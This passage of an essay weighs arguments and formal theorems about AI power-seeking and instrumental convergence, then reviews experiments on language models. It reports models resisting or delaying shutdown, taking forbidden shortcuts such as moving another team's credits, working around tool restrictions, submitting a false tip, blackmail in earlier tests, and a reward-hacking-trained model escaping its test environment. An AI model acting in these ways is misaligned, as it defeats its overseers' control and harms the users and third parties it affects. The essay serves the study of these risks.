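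He also thought people had misread the essay as a prediction that models would not cheat. Language models often find unintended ways to earn reward, such as writing a program that outputs the expected test answers. This is consistent with his argument, because a training process that rewards cheating strengthens cheating. His claim was about agents that want to increase the reward signal itself, for instance by editing the code that calculates it. He pointed out that when Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude to do this in small steps, Claude almost never did.

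### Agents that plan for something other than reward

An agent doesn't need to want reward to have a reason to seek power. If the robot plans ahead to keep the floor clear of rubbish, it can do so only while it is switched on. Turner reasons in a similar way in his essay when he says the robot would leave the button alone because pressing it would change its goals. He wrote that an agent would avoid the button for most goals it might learn, "by instrumental convergence". Keeping one's goals unchanged is on Bostrom's list of convergent aims. Pope added that such an agent would probably want control of the button, to stop anyone from using it to change its goals. Separating reward from goals therefore removes one reason to expect power-seeking, but another remains if training produces agents that plan towards goals.

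Turner's 2024 memo covers models trained to predict text and then lightly adjusted with human feedback, and it explicitly excludes systems that developers train to act on their own. In the comments, a reader asked about training a powerful AI for a very long time on tasks that reward outcomes, until it learns to pursue outcomes in many kinds of situation. Turner agreed that this might well be a serious mistake. "You train for agency, you might well get agency", he wrote, and he thought that agency might be broad in scope. He still didn't think it would lead to disaster by default. His criticism is therefore much stronger for models that mostly imitate text than for systems that developers deliberately train to carry out long tasks.

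In November 2024 Turner made a new argument for power-seeking that involves no counting. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks independently, and many tasks involve gaining some power, so training will repeatedly reward these systems for gaining it. Turner saw a decent chance that some of them will come to value power for its own sake and seek it when nobody has asked them to. The argument relies on the same account of reward as his 2022 essay, in which training strengthens the actions that lead to reward. It is weakest in its last step, from being rewarded for gaining power to valuing power itself. The robot that learned to clear up rubbish might have learned to value clean floors, or only to grab rubbish when it sees some. Likewise, a system rewarded for gaining access to accounts could have learned something much narrower than valuing power.

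Turner and Pope proposed a different account of what training produces, called shard theory. In this theory, a trained network has many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, which become active in different situations. For example, someone may care more about a friend when the friend is in the room. Such a system has no single goal to maximise, so theorems about agents with one utility function fit it badly. It can still plan, but if concern for people is one of its stronger shards, that concern can count against a plan to gain power.

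Turner and his colleagues found some support for this idea in a small network trained to find cheese in mazes. When they changed one number inside the network, it often went to a location they had chosen instead. So at least one trained network contained something like an adjustable goal. This resembles the retargetability in the 2022 theorem, except that the researchers changed a goal inside the finished network rather than a setting of the training process. The network only moved through mazes, so the experiment doesn't provide evidence about power-seeking.

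This is close to what Turner still thinks the theorems are good for. In his note to Ngo, he wrote that they yield interesting conclusions about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". By this he meant an agent that represents possible outcomes in its own terms, scores them and chooses by score. For such an agent, the parameter in the 2022 theorem can stand for these internal scores, and the theorem no longer involves a reward function. Turner thought the 2022 paper was informative about decision-makers that "care about things", such as how many diamonds or paperclips a choice leads to. He also thought it was better than the other paper for explaining concerns about power-seeking to machine-learning researchers, because it does not require optimal policies and "actually has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents".

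Turner later called both papers irrelevant counting arguments. This doesn't contradict his earlier judgement, which was about a different use of the theorem. The theorem can show how a planner's choices would change as its goals vary, but not which goals training will give the planner, or whether training will produce a planner at all.

Turner defended this distinction in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, where "psychology" means anything that affects how an AI picks its next action. He was answering people who believe the plans themselves are dangerous, such as Rob Bensinger, who had written in 2023 that if someone picked a random plan from all those that would achieve an extremely ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Turner replied that picking plans at random is already an assumption about how an AI chooses. An honest AI with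 a safety filter would reject a dangerous plan and keep looking for a safe one. It might succeed less often as a result, by an amount that depends on the world, but whether it accepts the lower success rate depends on its psychology.

A commenter thought this was true but not enough, and gave the example of two gas containers connected by an open door. Someone who closes the door will practically never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because hardly any arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A device that tracked every particle and opened and closed the door at the right moments could trap more, but that possibility doesn't make the usual explanation wrong. In the same way, "most successful plans are dangerous" might be a good first explanation of why a real AI would be dangerous, even if a different AI could choose safely. Turner disagreed somewhat, and the commenter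 said the discussion had not settled whether AI is like the gas.

The comparison works only if training is as blind to dangerous plans as the person at the door is to the particles. Training is not blind in general, since in the addition example it found one of the extremely rare functions that fit the examples and also add correctly. But correct addition is a simple pattern that all 992 examples share. Nobody has shown that a network can learn to avoid dangerous plans as easily, and developers can provide examples of avoiding them only where they can recognise a dangerous plan themselves.

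## What philosophers say the theorems do and do not support

Even if training produces agents that plan towards goals nobody can predict, those agents might all have a use for power and still leave people in charge. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the theorems give little reason to expect them to take control. In 2026 he kept the argument but cut his list of objections from five to three.

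### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad splits Bostrom's thesis into a premise and a conclusion. The premise, which he calls Goal Realization, is that some aims would help with many goals. The conclusion, Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would therefore pursue those aims. Thorstad doubts that the conclusion follows. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

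Goal Pursuit also doesn't specify how far the agents would go. Most people want a salary, for example, but only a few rob banks and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Thorstad therefore adds a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Under this claim, a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue such aims so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

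He thinks Carlsmith's argument needs this stronger claim. In Thorstad's restatement, Carlsmith predicts that by 2070:

1. people will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable price;
2. they will have strong incentives to do so;
3. aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy;
4. some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways;
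5. this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power;
6. that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence is the usual support for steps 3 and 4. But Goal Pursuit would be true even if every AI system sought only a little more computing time, and step 5 does not follow from that.

Thorstad asks for slightly more than Carlsmith's argument needs, because step 4 is about some misaligned systems rather than a wide range of intelligent agents. Humanity could also lose power without any one system aiming for that outcome. Bales and colleagues mention that capable systems could be copied easily, producing a huge population of them, and that people might hand over power voluntarily, for example by letting AI control military drones. These are reasonable answers, but they are predictions about deployment and cooperation, which the theorems don't model.

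Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the point about degree. They compare AI systems to countries, which seek power but do not usually destroy all their rivals, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

Carlsmith tries to close the gap by appealing to misalignment, since a badly misaligned system might not care what happens to people. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees, and that even a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned. The argument requires a system that hardly minds disempowering humanity, or one that values something else enough to do it anyway. Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will be so obtuse. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence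 that it understands morality but much weaker evidence that it is motivated to act morally, a distinction Thorstad himself drew in 2024.

### Resisting shutdown comes later in the argument

The theorem about shutdown is a response to a common objection to warnings about AI takeover, that someone would switch the system off. Thorstad places it between steps 4 and 5 of the argument, where a system already has dangerous aims and the open question is whether people can stop it. He calls this premise shifting, because the argument still needs a reason to expect those aims.

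Thorstad considers two arguments from the theorems to Turner and colleagues' conjecture about accumulating resources. The first is that resources keep an agent's options open, and that people might use their own resources to close off some of those options. He replies that an agent can value options without being willing to cause a catastrophe to keep them. The second is that the agents seek POWER. He replies that POWER is an ability to achieve goals, which an agent could want in order to save the whales.

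In 2024 Thorstad went further and wrote that an agent could seek power by shutting itself down, if it liked shutdown best. Whether this is true depends on which goals the average in POWER covers. Suppose an agent can either shut down, for a reward of 3, or enter a hall that leads to A, with a reward of 2, or B, with a reward of 1. If the average covers only this goal, shutdown has a POWER of 3 and the hall has 2. If it covers all six ways of assigning the three rewards, shutdown has 2 and the hall has 2.67. So Thorstad's remark is right for a single goal, but the theorem compares that goal with all its reshuffled versions.

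The best reply to the charge of premise shifting is that the theorem also covers harmless goals. If a robot whose only goal is to be in the garden resists being switched off, its designers have lost some control before anyone knows whether its goals are dangerous. That makes the theorem relevant to step 4 as well. It still doesn't show a loss of control on a large scale, because a robot can resist being switched off without disempowering humanity.

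### Dreamland

Thorstad's next objection uses the theorem's method of counting. He replaces the shutdown state with a closed network of states he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

Suppose a far-sighted agent can enter Dreamland or settle in A or B, and each final state has a different reward. If Dreamland has one state, it is equivalent to shutdown, and staying out is optimal for two-thirds of the possible assignments of rewards. If it has two, entering is optimal for half. If it has four, the highest reward is in Dreamland in four cases out of six, so entering is optimal for two-thirds of assignments. If it has 100, entering is optimal for 98%.

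The theorem can apply even when the agent isn't far-sighted. Thorstad borrows a small environment from Turner and colleagues in which the agent can shut down, enter a left room or enter a right room. The right room has an entrance and two other states, and the agent can stay in either of those two or move between them. If the agent can also stay put in Dreamland, three states there are enough to contain a copy of all its options in the right room. The theorem then favours Dreamland over the right room at every discount rate.

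This leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive options. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers could remove the threat by providing a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad finds this plausible, but then we could no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states. The same would apply to the original result, which depended on shutdown being only one state.

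Turner answered the objection about the action log by saying that real goals ignore such details, and the same reply works here. Staying out is again optimal for two-thirds of the goals that treat all of Dreamland alike. But this reply is the second of Thorstad's options, and it depends on knowing which goals agents have.

Dreamland would not work as a safety measure, however. A robot rewarded for being in the garden gains nothing from counting sheep, no matter how many there are. A computer that counts sheep can also be switched off. Once the model includes someone who can do that, there is again a single off state, and most goals that favour Dreamland would favour keeping the power on. I think Dreamland fails as a safety measure because real goals are not a random sample, and that the case therefore succeeds as a criticism of the counting.

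### The agent that likes shutdown best

The same environment has eight states: the start, shutdown and three in each room. Thorstad imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2, two in the right room at 1, and the rest at 0. This agent shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s makes it go right instead.

There are 1,680 different ways to assign these eight numbers to the states. For an agent that cares only about the long run, shutdown is strictly best in 321 of them and ties for best in another 149. In the remaining 1,210, going into one of the rooms is strictly better. Thorstad calls this counting "motivationally inert" because it has no effect on the agent, which acts on the values it has and not on reshuffled versions of them.

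A more charitable reading is that the agent was lucky, because slightly different training might have given it one of the other 1,679 sets of values, most of which do not favour shutdown. Thorstad answers with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more reshuffled versions of his values, most of which favour crime, without making him any more likely to have one of them.

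Krakovna and Kramar can partly answer Thorstad because they reshuffle only the rewards of states the agent never visited in training. His example involves old ladies and robbery, which a decent upbringing covers, so it is about situations like those in training. It counts against their result only if good values carry over to situations unlike any in training. Thorstad expects this of capable systems with broad training, but his example doesn't show it.

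Another reply treats the reshuffling as a description of an observer's ignorance. Someone who knew the eight numbers but had no idea which states they belonged to should expect the agent to avoid shutdown, whether or not the agent could easily have been different. This makes the count meaningful, but developers know more than this observer does. Bales and colleagues point out that human intentions, training materials and technical limits will constrain an AI system's goals. They ask anyone who thinks these constraints are an illusion to give clearer reasons.

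In 2024, Thorstad raised a related objection to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which an agent takes resources from regions it values less. He argued that designers could give the region where people live a high weight, so the agent would move resources into it. But the weight determines only how much the agent values the region, not which outcomes it prefers there.

One of Thorstad's objections in the 2024 paper, dropped from the 2026 version, does not apply to the 2022 theorem. He objected that the agents in the models are supposed to be wise enough to overpower humanity but simple enough for basic reinforcement learning to describe. Turner and Tadepalli's proof requires only a retargetable agent, which need not be that simple. The other objections still apply. The proof still counts reshuffled parameters, and a large enough Dreamland would still be the larger set of outcomes. The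 proof also excludes a person who would refuse to rob the old lady whatever the reward, because changing the reward would not change that person's choice.

### Gallow: more choices, but not more safety

Thorstad draws on a result from *Instrumental Divergence*, by another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow. Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that the desires of a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, are a random sample, and asks what she would probably do. He separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. For example, he says a billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he won't try to earn it because he values his time more and would probably fail.

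In Gallow's model, Sia assigns a number to every way the world could be. No world is likely to suit her better than any other, high and low numbers are equally likely, and knowing one number doesn't help predict the others. She then picks the act with the highest expected value. In a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to pick either, whatever they lead to. Among three or more, she is slightly more likely to pick acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a certain outcome and each of two others leads to a coin toss between two outcomes. If the numbers follow a bell curve, she picks the certain outcome about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%. Averaging two outcomes pulls an act's value towards the middle, so the certain outcome is more often the best, and also more often the worst.

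When decisions come in a series, Sia also favours choices that lead to more choices. Suppose she is offered five prizes, one a day, and must take one of them. She takes the first prize only if it is her favourite, so she waits with probability 4/5. Turner and colleagues found the same effect.

Gallow then shows that favouring later choices is different from wanting to survive. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she lives, she faces the same choice again. With at most two rounds, she can stop at once, play once or play twice, and two of those three plans begin with roulette. Even allowing for her slight preference for certainty, she plays in the first round about 64% of the time. Her desires are random, so she is as likely to welcome death as to dislike it.

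The preference for choices also does not clearly favour getting rid of people. People might threaten Sia's existence, and so her later choices. But other thinking beings also force decisions on an agent, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. A plan to eliminate humanity would also depend on how people responded, which leaves a lot to chance. In an online discussion, Gallow said that power-seeking plans are more likely to be chosen because they are more numerous, but less likely because they are less predictable, and that he had no idea which effect would be larger. Even a definite bias towards an option might not make it likely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are not likely to say either.

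Of the items on Bostrom's list, Gallow most clearly supports keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that makes her take the first. If she also cares about whether her desires change, there are three possible results, two of which she can reach only by keeping them. She therefore keeps them with probability 2/3. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the general principle, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

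Bales and colleagues noticed that Gallow's negative results depend on random desires just as much as the positive results do. Sia's recklessness in the roulette example is poor evidence about the systems developers will build, because they would be unlikely to deploy a system that was indifferent between finishing its work and destroying itself.

### Tarsney: when power is worth having

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is true in the idea of convergence. He thinks the earlier theorems assume too much about goals and environments, such as that an agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. In his model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree. At some points the agent chooses the branch, at others chance determines the branch, and every path ends in one of a fixed set of at least three outcomes. The agent cares only about the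 outcome and maximises expected utility. Its position in the tree determines which lotteries, or probability distributions over the outcomes, it can bring about.

Tarsney calls a utility function random if any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any reshuffling of it, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. He does not require independent or uniform utilities, so his results hold for a much wider range of distributions than Gallow's.

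Tarsney then defines three grades of instrumental convergence. Suppose a random agent must choose between two positions, one of which ranks higher on some scale. The scale is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent always chooses the higher one with probability 1. He proves results for four ways in which one position can offer a wider range of lotteries than another.

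| What the more powerful position offers | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve in every direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve in every direction | Strict |

For example, suppose one position guarantees outcome X and another lets the agent choose X or Y. Among agents with random preferences, half prefer Y and take the second position. The other half prefer X, which they can get from either position, so they toss a coin. In total, 75% take the second position.

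"Room to improve in every direction" means that the agent gets better at achieving whatever it wants. Suppose it can aim at any of three outcomes with either of two tools. The weak tool succeeds half the time and the strong one 90% of the time, and a failure leads to either of the other outcomes with equal probability. If the agent values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the weak tool is worth 0.625 and the strong one 0.925. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others wants the strong tool. An agent with the values above would accept up to a 32% risk of the worst outcome to get it.

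That willingness to take risks is part of Tarsney's answer to Gallow, who had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, Gallow wrote, it is valuable only in the way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney admits that his first two proofs are elementary, but they show when an agent would make sacrifices for power. He adds that, with some idealisation, they cover several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and an agent that survives could usually get the same one by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, since the agent can ignore what it learns.

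Relabelling weakens the result because an extra lottery may not make an option more likely to be chosen. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Down therefore offers a copy of up's lottery with the first two outcomes swapped, plus one more lottery. But the third outcome always has a probability of 1/6, so agents go up if they prefer the first outcome to the second and down if they prefer the second, and agents with random preferences split evenly.

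Tarsney also proves that no scale can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gets 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and 5/6 from the alternative. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, gets 1/3 from ruling out a bad outcome and 1/2 from the alternative. The two agents choose different positions, so ranking either position as more powerful would not predict both choices. Most real choices close some options and open others, so Tarsney thinks convergence may often have little predictive value.

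Absolute power is different, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could do no better in any other position, whatever its goal. An agent with nearly absolute power would do nearly as well. In the last example, being able to bring about any outcome with a probability of 0.9 is worth 0.9 to the agent that is hard to please, far more than the 1/2 it could get otherwise. But it is worth only 0.97 to the agent that is easy to please, which can already get 1 by ruling out the bad outcome. Tarsney makes the same exception for near-absolute power, which would tempt most agents unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it meant sacrificing a lot.

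Convergence therefore predicts more if one AI system has a good chance of overpowering everyone else. It predicts much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot control everything, and pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet life. Carlsmith thus offers a reason, missing from the earlier theorems, why an AI system might seek an extreme degree of power. His conclusion also depends on how capable and isolated the system is.

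One agent's power need not reduce another's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any toppings by asking, so each has absolute power over the order. He expects agents to compete for power when they want different things and will not defer, but he leaves the proof to others. He also does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals. His model assumes that agents maximise expected utility perfectly, an assumption Turner and Tadepalli had dropped.

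### Where the three disagree

All three philosophers accept that agents with random goals would tend to keep their options open in at least some decisions. None thinks this alone makes catastrophe likely, and all three say that a prediction would require knowing more about the goals AI systems will have. They disagree about how much the formal results add. Thorstad thinks they give little support to Carlsmith's argument. Gallow finds Bostrom's thesis mostly false but partly true. Tarsney thinks that power is a convergent goal, and that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is enough to worry about.

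Much of the disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney comes from what they count as an outcome. Tarsney's agent can reach the same outcome by different routes, so one position can offer everything another does and more. Gallow usually includes Sia's choices in the description of the world. If she wants to calculate digits of π without interruption, a world where she first stops to overpower humanity counts as a different outcome from one where she doesn't, even if she ends up with just as many digits. No choice then offers everything another does, so Tarsney's two strongest results never apply.

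Absolute power also becomes impossible in that case, as Tarsney acknowledges for sufficiently detailed descriptions of outcomes. An agent that wants people to govern themselves cannot achieve this by taking control, however capable it is, whereas an agent that wants only a certain number of paperclips can get them that way. Tarsney's argument about near-absolute power is therefore strongest for agents that don't care how they reach their goals, unlike Thorstad when he refuses to rob a bank.

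## What tests of trained language models add

While Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney debated what the theorems imply, other researchers in 2025 and 2026 tested how language models behave. They gave the models tasks that included chances to avoid shutdown, gain resources or break rules. Because the theorems are mathematically proven, these experiments can provide evidence only about the inference Turner came to reject, that most training runs produce what most reward functions favour.

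To test that step, researchers would need to vary the goals or training rewards, offer each resulting system a choice between more options and fewer, and count how many systems choose each. For example, they could train agents on a job that can be finished in three ways, each with a different reward. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three endings, so they would train six agents, one for each assignment. They would then give each agent a command that was not in its training and that ends its session before the job is done.

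If nearly all the agents declined to use the command, that would fit Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about goals compatible with training. But agents that were only in the habit of carrying on would decline too, so the researchers could offer a second command that ends the session but lets a copy of the agent finish the job the way the agent prefers. An agent that avoids shutdown only to achieve its goal would have no reason to decline the second command.

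Most published experiments keep the model fixed and vary the prompt or scenario. They can show that a model sometimes acts to avoid shutdown, but not what share of goals or training rewards would lead to this behavior.

### Responses to shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which each model worked through a series of questions. Partway through, the model learned that asking for the next question would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later questions. They concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems and be hard to remove. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* replies that most of the results for twelve of the models could equally count as evidence against widespread resistance.

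It is also unclear what the positive results mean. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a follow-up analysis that found that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to the prompt explained much of the behaviour. A model may carry on because it thinks its main instruction is to answer the questions and is obeying it.

Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models into acute crises that threatened them with shutdown, and the models acted to preserve themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates this as weak evidence. Some models reasoned about their value to the organisation rather than their own survival, and the harmful action was the only one that preserved the model's goal. The design also leaves out what matters most in the theorems, the number of outcomes on each side of the choice. It gives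 the model one option on each side, so counting options doesn't predict which one it will choose.

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on more ordinary decisions, such as whether to report an error, give up permissions or hand work to a replacement. They counted it as self-preservation when an agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse its shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining instead of doing what its user needed. This happened in 26.4% of episodes across 15 models from six developers. Agents sometimes promised to take a step and never did.

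The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and depended strongly on the pressures in the scenario and the type of decision. Both models come from Google, so the same company can produce systems with very different tendencies. This is compatible with the theorems, which do not address how often developers who want to avoid a behaviour will succeed. But the variation means that knowing most goals favour a behaviour is a poor guide to what any particular model will do.

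### Does the model do it because it is useful?

The study by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues comes closest to including the control needed to test the theorems. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a simulated computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running on a budget that was too small, and could take credits from another team without approval. In another, it had to submit analyses before its machine went out of service, and could interfere with the shutdown instead.

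Every model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per condition. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The counts in the table are derived from the published totals and differences.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Policy forbids the shortcut; official route works | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, but the policy is vague | 14 |
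| Same as the first, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, which is useful | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, which is useless | 1 |
| Policy forbids the shortcut; official route fails | 37 |

The models took a permitted shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't, so they were responding at least partly to its usefulness, as an agent planning towards a goal would. Dramatic language about the stakes made no difference, but closing off the official route made the shortcut about nine times as common. An audit of the 86 positive cases found that the shortcut served the task in 83, and that in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first.

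Of the 86 cases behind the headline rate, 18 occurred where the policy permitted the shortcut, so the rate needs careful interpretation. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none in 168 runs each, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in 16.7% of its runs, compared with a rate of 64% in the test by Zhang and colleagues, but the two studies count different things. Neither figure is a general rate of self-preservation.

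Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. The models seldom took the shortcuts in the other four tasks, which accounted for the other 13. In one of those four, the agent could keep hidden notes for future sessions, which looks more like gathering power for future goals than any of the other shortcuts. The models mostly broke rules when doing so would finish their current task.

Although the tasks have different objectives, the results can't be read as a comparison across goals. Each task has its own shortcut, so the same choice was never tested under two different goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that evidence of usefulness within a task doesn't establish convergence across final goals. They also found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

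### What changes during training

If reinforcement learning gives models goals, and most goals favour power, one might expect more of this training to produce more power-seeking. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to favour the better of two answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems such as mathematics and coding and rewards the correct ones.

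The researchers gave the model the same 76 prompts at 16 points in this process. The prompts came from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark by Yufei He and colleagues about shutdown, self-copying, hacking and deception. Another language model judged whether each response showed the behaviour. The rate was 25% after imitation and 38% after the preference stage. It peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. For a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 36% after imitation to 22% at the end, though the researchers didn't test it in between.

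This result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more reinforcement learning means more power-seeking, but the theorems don't imply that rule. They compare different rewards, whereas this study followed one training run. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a reward for correct mathematics gives a model little reason to learn about acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown.

The measurement is also fairly rough. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at the peak, though on 88% at the end. The model was responding to described situations, and some of the prompts were leading. One tells it that climate sceptics may disrupt a conference it is organising and asks whether it would consider subtle ways of handling them. The model may have stopped writing objectionable responses without losing whatever produced them. The researchers also cut off each response at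 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, so if later versions reasoned for longer, some of their responses may have been cut off before the objectionable part.

The wording of a prompt can change this behaviour more than any of this training did. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) used the same benchmark and added a short text to the prompt that either encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Qwen3-30B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, showed it 81.69% of the time with the encouraging text and 2.82% with the discouraging text.

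The added text redirects the model easily, but this differs from Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability. Their swaps change only the values of outcomes, while the added text is an instruction to show the tendency or avoid it. An experimenter can get nearly any rate by choosing the text, so the rates don't show what share of goals would produce the behaviour. In practice, it is encouraging that an instruction of a few words removed most of the behaviour, at least in answers to a benchmark.

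### Unintended actions on real websites

Laboratory scenarios are artificial, so what models do in real use deserves some weight. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data or got around limits on its own tools. Some of the cases involved US government agencies' websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported over the summer.

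Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The article also covers a different kind of mistake. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The site's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

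Whether any of these actions is power-seeking in the formal sense depends on what else Claude could have done. Stopping leaves an agent few options, and gaining access to new data gives it more. Many of the workarounds would therefore qualify, but so would almost any step that keeps a task going. The false tip probably would not qualify, since sending it gave Claude no new ability. Because the formal definition classifies actions by their effect on the agent's options, it is little help in explaining why Claude acted.

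"Persistence" seems to me a better description than "power-seeking". The theorems explain why many different goals would favour the same kind of action, but each of these cases involved one assigned task, and that task alone gave Claude a reason not to stop. "Power-seeking" would fit better if Claude had kept its access for later or gathered access that no task called for, but none of Anthropic's four categories describes that. A list of incidents also leaves out the times Claude did stop, so we can't tell from it how common the behaviour is.

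### Imitation, reward for success, or convergence

Models could learn self-protection from stories. In earlier experiments, Claude had resorted to blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The company has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in those tests. Imitation is a plausible explanation where the scenario reads like fiction, but it fits the office tasks less well, because existential framing had no effect there and the usefulness of the shortcut had a large one.

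For those tasks, and for persistence on websites, the more likely cause is that training rewards success. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training tasks a model can cheat on, or can solve only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. A model that has often earned reward by getting past obstacles will probably try to get past them again when the permitted method fails.

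Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model would break out of its test environment and attack other systems to complete its task. The same model before this training did not go as far, and neither did several public Claude models. Because the experiment changed the training and kept the test fixed, it is better evidence about causes than any comparison of prompts. It also bears on Turner's argument about reward, because the model would tamper with its own reward function. However, Turner's prediction was about ordinary training, which this was not. The researchers also picked the environments for their flaws and did not vary which outcomes earned the rewards.

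Reward for success is partly compatible with instrumental convergence, though. Developers train agents on many tasks, and access, money and more running time help with a lot of them. If models learn to pursue each task as a goal, those goals are the sort Omohundro had in mind with his chess robot, and the office experiment found the sensitivity to usefulness that his argument predicts. This evidence should reduce doubts that a machine without a survival instinct would ever act to stay on, and it makes the theorems' conclusion about shutdown somewhat more credible for trained systems.

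It supports the informal argument at least as much, since the reasoning "the job won't get done if I am off" doesn't depend on counting reward functions. In the same experiments, some agents gave up the job they had been given. When the budget task could not be completed by the official route, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1, another of the ten models, moved 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later.
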